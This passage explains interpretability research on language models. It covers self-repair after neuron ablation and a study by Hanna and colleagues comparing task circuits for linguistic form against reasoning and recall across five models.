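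Two concepts may share a neuron even if ablating it harms performance on only one of them, because later layers can compensate for the missing activity, which researchers call self-repair. For example, if fairness and loyalty tasks both use a neuron but later layers can compensate only on loyalty tasks, silencing the neuron will harm performance only on fairness tasks.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether a task's neurons and other components are sufficient for it as well as necessary. They compared ten tasks in five language models. Half the tasks depended on linguistic form, such as grammar and word meaning, and half on using language to reason or recall facts. For each task they found a circuit, a small part of the model that can still do the task when the activations everywhere else come from a misleading prompt. They then compared the circuits in two ways.

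The circuits for tasks about form overlapped little with each other or with the circuits for other tasks, so overlap alone gave no reason to group the form tasks together. The researchers then tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. The circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on reasoning or recall, and the circuits for reasoning and recall also did better on tasks of their own kind. The tasks within each group therefore seem to have more in common than the overlap between their circuits suggests.
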